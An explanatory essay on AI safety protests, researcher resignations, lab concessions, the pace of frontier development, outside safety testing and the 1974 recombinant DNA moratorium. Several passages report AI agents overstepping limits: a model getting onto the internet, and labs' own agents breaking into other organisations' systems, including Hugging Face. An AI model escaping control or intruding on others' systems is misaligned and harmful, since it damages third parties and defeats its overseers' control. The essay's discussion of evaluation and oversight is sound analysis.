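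The council was considering several bills. One, sponsored by Menin, would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies paid after their reports. Others would let people harmed by AI systems sue developers in some circumstances and require outside validation before companies could deploy certain systems in the city. Menin's bill would not have rewarded Coxon, who had not reported a violation. A city also has little power over training elsewhere, so the hearing was mainly a chance to question the companies in public.

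### Opinion, the midterms and the share offering

Nobody has shown that Coxon changed public opinion. The data centre polls reflect attitudes formed before his thread, and they included no questions about extinction or a halt to training. The institute's 2025 poll did include superhuman AI, but it was conducted nearly a year earlier. Measuring his effect would have required asking similar samples the same question shortly before and after 8 September.

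The November midterms are also difficult to interpret. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for action on AI risk, announced in its *AI Safety Newsletter* on 10 November that the results favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. Those candidates may have won for other reasons, and support for regulation is much broader than support for a halt. The winners take their seats in January, so they cannot have affected what Congress did in 2026.

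Anthropic went ahead with its share offering. By 5 October the Straits Times had run a headline saying that Anthropic had warned of "existential risks to humanity" in its filing. Companies selling shares in the United States must disclose material risks, and Anthropic would have found it hard to leave out extinction after its safety staff had discussed it in public. In late November the centre's newsletter reported accusations of recklessness against Anthropic as it went public.

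### What changed at Anthropic

The clearest change in practice was the arrival of outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from the testing group METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with desks and equipment in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture.

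Amodei had promised this four days after Coxon resigned. He did not give the resignation as a reason for his essay, and METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year. The resignation may have affected when Amodei published, but he probably did not develop a three-step plan for the whole industry in four days. Anthropic's 14-day wait and the delay to its next pretraining run came in November and were much milder than the ban Coxon had in mind. OpenAI halted training 12 days after Coxon's thread, but it did so because one of its models had got onto the internet.

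The evaluators' first results appeared on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. An outside group had now publicly questioned Anthropic's judgement on the danger Coxon resigned over, using internal evidence that he could not have published.

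Readers could not check most of that evidence. Anthropic had removed most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion report on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. Amodei had described the evaluators' job as checking safety practices, reporting incidents and assessing alignment, which leaves the decision to stop a training run with Anthropic.

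## Which demands were met, and why

After most of the protests, companies made concessions on contracts, disclosure or access but kept control over how fast they developed AI. The table rates how far any change that followed can be attributed to the protest, even if the change was smaller than the protesters wanted.

| Demand | Cost to the company | Who could grant it | Outcome | Did it last? | Attribution |
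|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018: leave Project Maven | A contract, and later a $10 billion bid | Google | Met | Weapons ban lasted until February 2025 | Strong |
| Pause letter, 2023: halt training above GPT-4's level | Speed | All labs together, or governments | Not met | – | None for training; moderate for the public agenda |
| Extinction statement, 2023: make the risk a priority | None | Governments | Partly met | British institute still tests models | Moderate in Britain, weak in the US |
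| Leike, 2024: more computing power for safety | Scarce chips | OpenAI | Not met | – | Nothing to attribute |
| Kokotajlo and others, 2024: end the exit terms | Almost none | OpenAI | Met within days | Yes | Strong |
| "Right to Warn", 2024: let staff raise concerns | Low, except for the release of confidential information | Each lab; legislatures | Partly met | Mostly | Weak to moderate |
| Lab employees, 2024: sign SB 1047 | Audits, fines, possible bans on release | California's governor | Refused; a weaker law followed | SB 53 is in force | Weak |
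| Former OpenAI staff, 2025: keep nonprofit control | Freedom to restructure | OpenAI and two attorneys general | Partly met | So far | Weak to moderate |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025: prohibit it | The labs' main goal | Governments | Not met | – | Nothing to attribute |
| Google and OpenAI staff, 2026: refuse two military uses | Pentagon contracts | Each company | Not met; OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms | No later change known | Weak; customers and lawyers also pressed |
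| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026: support tools for pacing | Low | US government | Mostly unmet; labs built some tools | Too early to tell | Weak to moderate |
| Coxon, 2026: stop racing | Speed | Labs and governments | Not met | – | Weak |

The table suggests that specific demands succeed when labs give up little by meeting them, and that demands to slow down fail. OpenAI dropped its exit terms in six days and gave up almost nothing by doing so, while no lab halted training at the request of the 2023 signatories. But the demands to slow down were also among the vaguest, and no single company could grant them in full, so these cases do not show whether the demands failed because labs would have had to give up speed.

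It helps to look at cases where the request was clear and one company could decide alone. Jan Leike wanted computing power that OpenAI had already promised his team, as a stated percentage. He didn't get it, probably because the same chips could build products. This fits the pattern. Project Maven does not, because Google gave up real money, including a bid for a far larger contract. Google's 2026 Pentagon contract doesn't fit either, because Google signed without a surveillance guarantee that would have cost it little. (Google's employees had asked for much more than this, so it was not a straightforward refusal of their demand.)

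A better rule is that a company gives way when refusing would hurt it more than agreeing. In 2018 Google risked losing engineers it found hard to replace. In 2024 leaked documents had embarrassed OpenAI over its exit terms. In 2025 two attorneys general could block OpenAI's restructuring, and with it a large investment. But a lab that refuses to pause loses almost nothing as long as its competitors refuse too.

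The training pauses of 2026 also fit this rule, although they slowed the labs somewhat. The labs had more to lose by continuing because their own agents had broken into other companies' systems, and the protesters had little to do with that.

The rule rests on about a dozen cases, and it is easy to call a concession minor after a company has made it. Concessions can also become harder to keep. Anthropic's pause pledge required little of the company in 2023, and Anthropic withdrew the pledge when it expected to have to honor it. Google dropped its weapons ban once military work became more attractive. The concessions most likely to last are those that remain easy to keep, like the new exit terms, or that an outsider can enforce, like the conditions on OpenAI's restructuring.

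### The pace of development since 2023

The labs have not slowed down overall. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI.

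Labs are also releasing models more often. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts the flagship models of seven companies and finds that the average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. Some of the decline comes from companies that were only getting started in 2023. Counting only OpenAI and Anthropic models avoids this problem, and the average gap still fell from 73 days in 2023 to 18 in 2026, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), a Chinese news report.

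A lab can release more models without making faster progress, by dividing the same improvement into smaller steps or releasing cheaper versions of a model. Epoch AI corrects for this when it tests whether progress has accelerated. Its capability index, which combines many tests into one score, is a better measure of progress than the number of releases. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year.

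The leading model also changes more often. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year and that no later model has stayed there for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change three or four times during a six-month pause, so a lab that paused alone appears to give up much more than it would have in 2023.

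### What a steady trend cannot show

These figures do not rule out an effect from the protests, because nobody knows how fast development would have been without them. Suppose training computation would otherwise have grown sixfold a year instead of fivefold. After three years, the largest training runs would have been $(6/5)^3 \approx 1.7$ times their actual size. That would be a substantial effect, but a graph of actual training runs would show only steady fivefold growth.

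Short pauses are also too small to see in the computation trend. With fivefold annual growth, a delay of $\delta$ years lowers the trend by a factor of $5^{\delta}$. A two-week pause lowers it by about 6%, and a six-month pause by a factor of only 2.2. Individual models differ by much more than that. Epoch AI estimates $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ operations for xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, nearly eight times its estimate of $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-5, from August 2025, although it labels both figures as speculative. Computation also doesn't measure monitoring and security, where labs made some of their biggest changes in 2026.

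An apparent slowdown would not prove that a protest worked, either. By Epoch AI's measure, no lab released a better model than GPT-4 for a year, longer than the six months the letter's signatories had wanted. Growth in new computing capacity also fell, from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But Google was developing Gemini in 2023, and OpenAI was following an existing plan. Epoch AI links the unusual growth in computing capacity in 2023 to the rush for chips after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

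The trend does rule out a long halt by all the leading labs. Two years without larger training runs would have left them behind the trend by a factor of 25, a gap that would be hard to miss.

### Time for safety testing

Outside testers often have only days to examine a new model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* cites a Financial Times report that testers had six months for GPT-4 but just days for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen compiled the testing periods that labs and testers have disclosed. An AI model did most of this research and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual figures may be wrong.

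| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Up to a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
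| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The drop from six months is less dramatic than it looks, because that figure seems to cover all of the testing of GPT-4, whereas each row here covers one outside group. METR had weeks with o3, so "just days" did not apply to everyone. Since late 2024 the periods have gone up and down without a clear trend. They are still shorter than the EU's Code of Practice recommends, which gives at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5 came close, with METR first getting access four weeks before release.

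Apollo Research, another testing group, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it would have needed much more time to develop suitable experiments. In July 2026 some testers said they were getting far less time than before, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed this on testing being voluntary. He said companies choose which testers to admit, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

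Outside evaluators' access to models has improved more than the time they are given to test them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that most evaluators could still only query a model and read its answers, though some had begun to see its written reasoning too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI went further in February and March 2026 and let METR test their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Access to internal models may be more useful than an extra week of testing before a release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a misaligned model can already do harm during training, and the break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument.

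### Ratings of the companies

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the best-known rating of safety practice, seven experts graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 out of 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above C- for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. Fortune (2025) reported that every company received a D or an F in this category in the previous edition. However, a small rise is weak evidence of improvement because each reviewer decides how to weight the evidence.

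The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, so its index is not an independent check on whether the protests worked. The panel included Stuart Russell, whom the institute had consulted about that letter, and David Krueger, who had initiated the extinction statement, so it may have graded harshly. The panel's most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. That finding depends little on grading, because readers can check it against the companies' own documents.

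The reviewers used evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so their grades do not reflect the summer's training pauses, the new monitoring systems or the evaluators now working inside Anthropic. These developments might have raised the grades.

### Leaving or staying

Researchers who think their employer is reckless disagree about whether to quit. Albert Hirschman argued in a 1970 book that employees have more influence when managers believe they might leave, but that the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, which leaves fewer critics inside. He also saw a risk in staying. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War had remained in President Johnson's administration, where colleagues listened politely to their doubts and carried on with the war.

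Leike's exit mainly benefited a competitor. He joined Anthropic later in May 2024 and continued his safety research there. OpenAI did not improve on the point he had raised, although losing good people to a rival should in principle give a company a reason to improve. A year later, Windows Central linked his complaint to the report of shortened safety tests. Leike may well have done more useful research at Anthropic than he could have at OpenAI, but his move from one frontier lab to another did not slow the race.

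Jacob Coxon left the industry, so no competitor gained from his departure. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. His warning got far more attention than Leike's, but after leaving he had nothing more to withhold from Anthropic.

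paddo draws a discouraging conclusion from the chief executive's agreement with Coxon, which is that the two men had never disagreed about the facts. If that is right, further warnings from departing researchers will not persuade executives of anything new. They could still influence voters and legislators, who have heard much less about what the labs believe.

Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic and supported Coxon in public, which may have been the more valuable act of the two. He kept his job leading alignment science and the influence over research that comes with it. But Anthropic did not announce a halt after he said it had no plan for aligning superintelligence, which is close to what Hirschman feared about dissenters who stay.

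Senior researchers face this problem too. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", Axios reported. OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier and was already training a more powerful model.

Resignations seem to work best together with employees speaking up from inside. Coxon needed Hubinger's confirmation, and Kokotajlo's refusal to sign OpenAI's exit papers had more effect once current employees began asking about their own contracts. The combination doesn't always work, though. Google faced both kinds of pressure in 2018 and backed down, but it faced both again in 2026 and kept its Pentagon contract.

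Both tactics may also become less effective as AI does more of the research. OpenAI's agents now produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work, according to Fortune (2026). At Anthropic, the share of AI research and development work that Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, 新智元 reported. Senior scientists may still be hard to replace for some time, though.

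### Whether protests backfire

Some critics think these protests do more harm than good. The letter's critics argued in 2023, for example, that warnings about AI's power help to sell it. The labs do sometimes describe their models as both dangerous and powerful. OpenAI released Astra as the first model it had rated critical for hacking ability, while its leaders talked about the arrival of AGI. But no one has measured whether warnings increase sales or investment.

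OpenAI's old exit contracts are evidence against the advertising theory, because the company is unlikely to have threatened to take back millions of dollars in equity to prevent criticism it saw as free publicity. The likely explanation is that general warnings about AI can make a company look important, whereas complaints about its own conduct damage it. Coxon's thread contained both, so its commercial effect is hard to guess.

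A second version is that protest intensifies competition between AI labs, and Anthropic is the best evidence for this. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they wanted a greater emphasis on safety. Three years later, the company had become one of the strongest competitors in the field, and its model Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long lead on Epoch AI's index.

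Anthropic's defenders can reply that Google, Meta and others would have competed with OpenAI anyway. Anthropic also published an early safety framework, and other labs adopted similar ones. Both points are reasonable, but they do not show that the field would have moved as fast without Anthropic. This criticism does not apply to Kokotajlo and Coxon, who neither started nor joined a frontier lab after leaving.

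Warnings might also intensify the AI race by convincing governments that they must win it. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, talks about AI that way, but the reason he gave was China, not anything the researchers had said. AI's commercial value would give governments a reason to compete even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The third version, that resignations strip labs of their most cautious people, is plausible for OpenAI, which lost many of its safety staff in 2024. Yet in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI second overall and first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic. OpenAI might have done better if those people had stayed, but the ranking shows that losing them did not prevent it from building one of the stronger testing programmes in a weak field.

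How much a lab loses also depends on how much influence the departing staff had. Leike's team struggled to get computing power while he was still there, so its members may have given up less influence by leaving than their job titles suggest. Some former staff, such as Steven Adler and Kokotajlo, have since put pressure on the labs from outside.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In 1974 biologists secured a voluntary halt that their whole field appears to have observed, which the 2023 signatories could not do. They had recently learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, a technique known as recombinant DNA. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten other scientists, writing as a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter in *Science* about the possible dangers. The ten included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed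 much of the technique.

The committee asked colleagues to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses. Other work could continue. The committee also asked for an international meeting early the next year, so everyone knew when the field would reconsider the halt.

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. About 140 participants agreed that most of the postponed work could go ahead under precautions matched to its estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into detailed guidelines. It later relaxed them as evidence grew that the early fears had been exaggerated.

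The moratorium held partly because the scientists who called it led the field and were giving up experiments of their own. Most of the work depended on public grants, so a scientist who ignored the field's leaders, or later the NIH, could lose funding. There was also little money to be made yet. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, until 1976.

Even so, nobody could verify the halt everywhere. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The moratorium bound scientists who worked in the open and cared about their standing with colleagues.

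AI lacks most of these conditions. Few of the prominent signatories in 2023 controlled a frontier training run. Many of those in 2026 worked on frontier models, but they did not offer to stop. Frontier labs get their money from investors and customers, who want them to go faster, and no public funder can cut off that money. The lead among labs now changes every few weeks. The United States has no AI regulator with leverage comparable to the NIH's. Safety frameworks use the biologists' idea of matching precautions to danger, but each lab writes and enforces its own.

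In one respect a pause in AI should be easier, because far fewer organisations can train a frontier model than could run a recombinant DNA experiment in 1974. AI researchers also have stronger evidence of danger. The biologists stopped before any accident, because of risks that later looked small. OpenAI and Anthropic announced their pauses after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.
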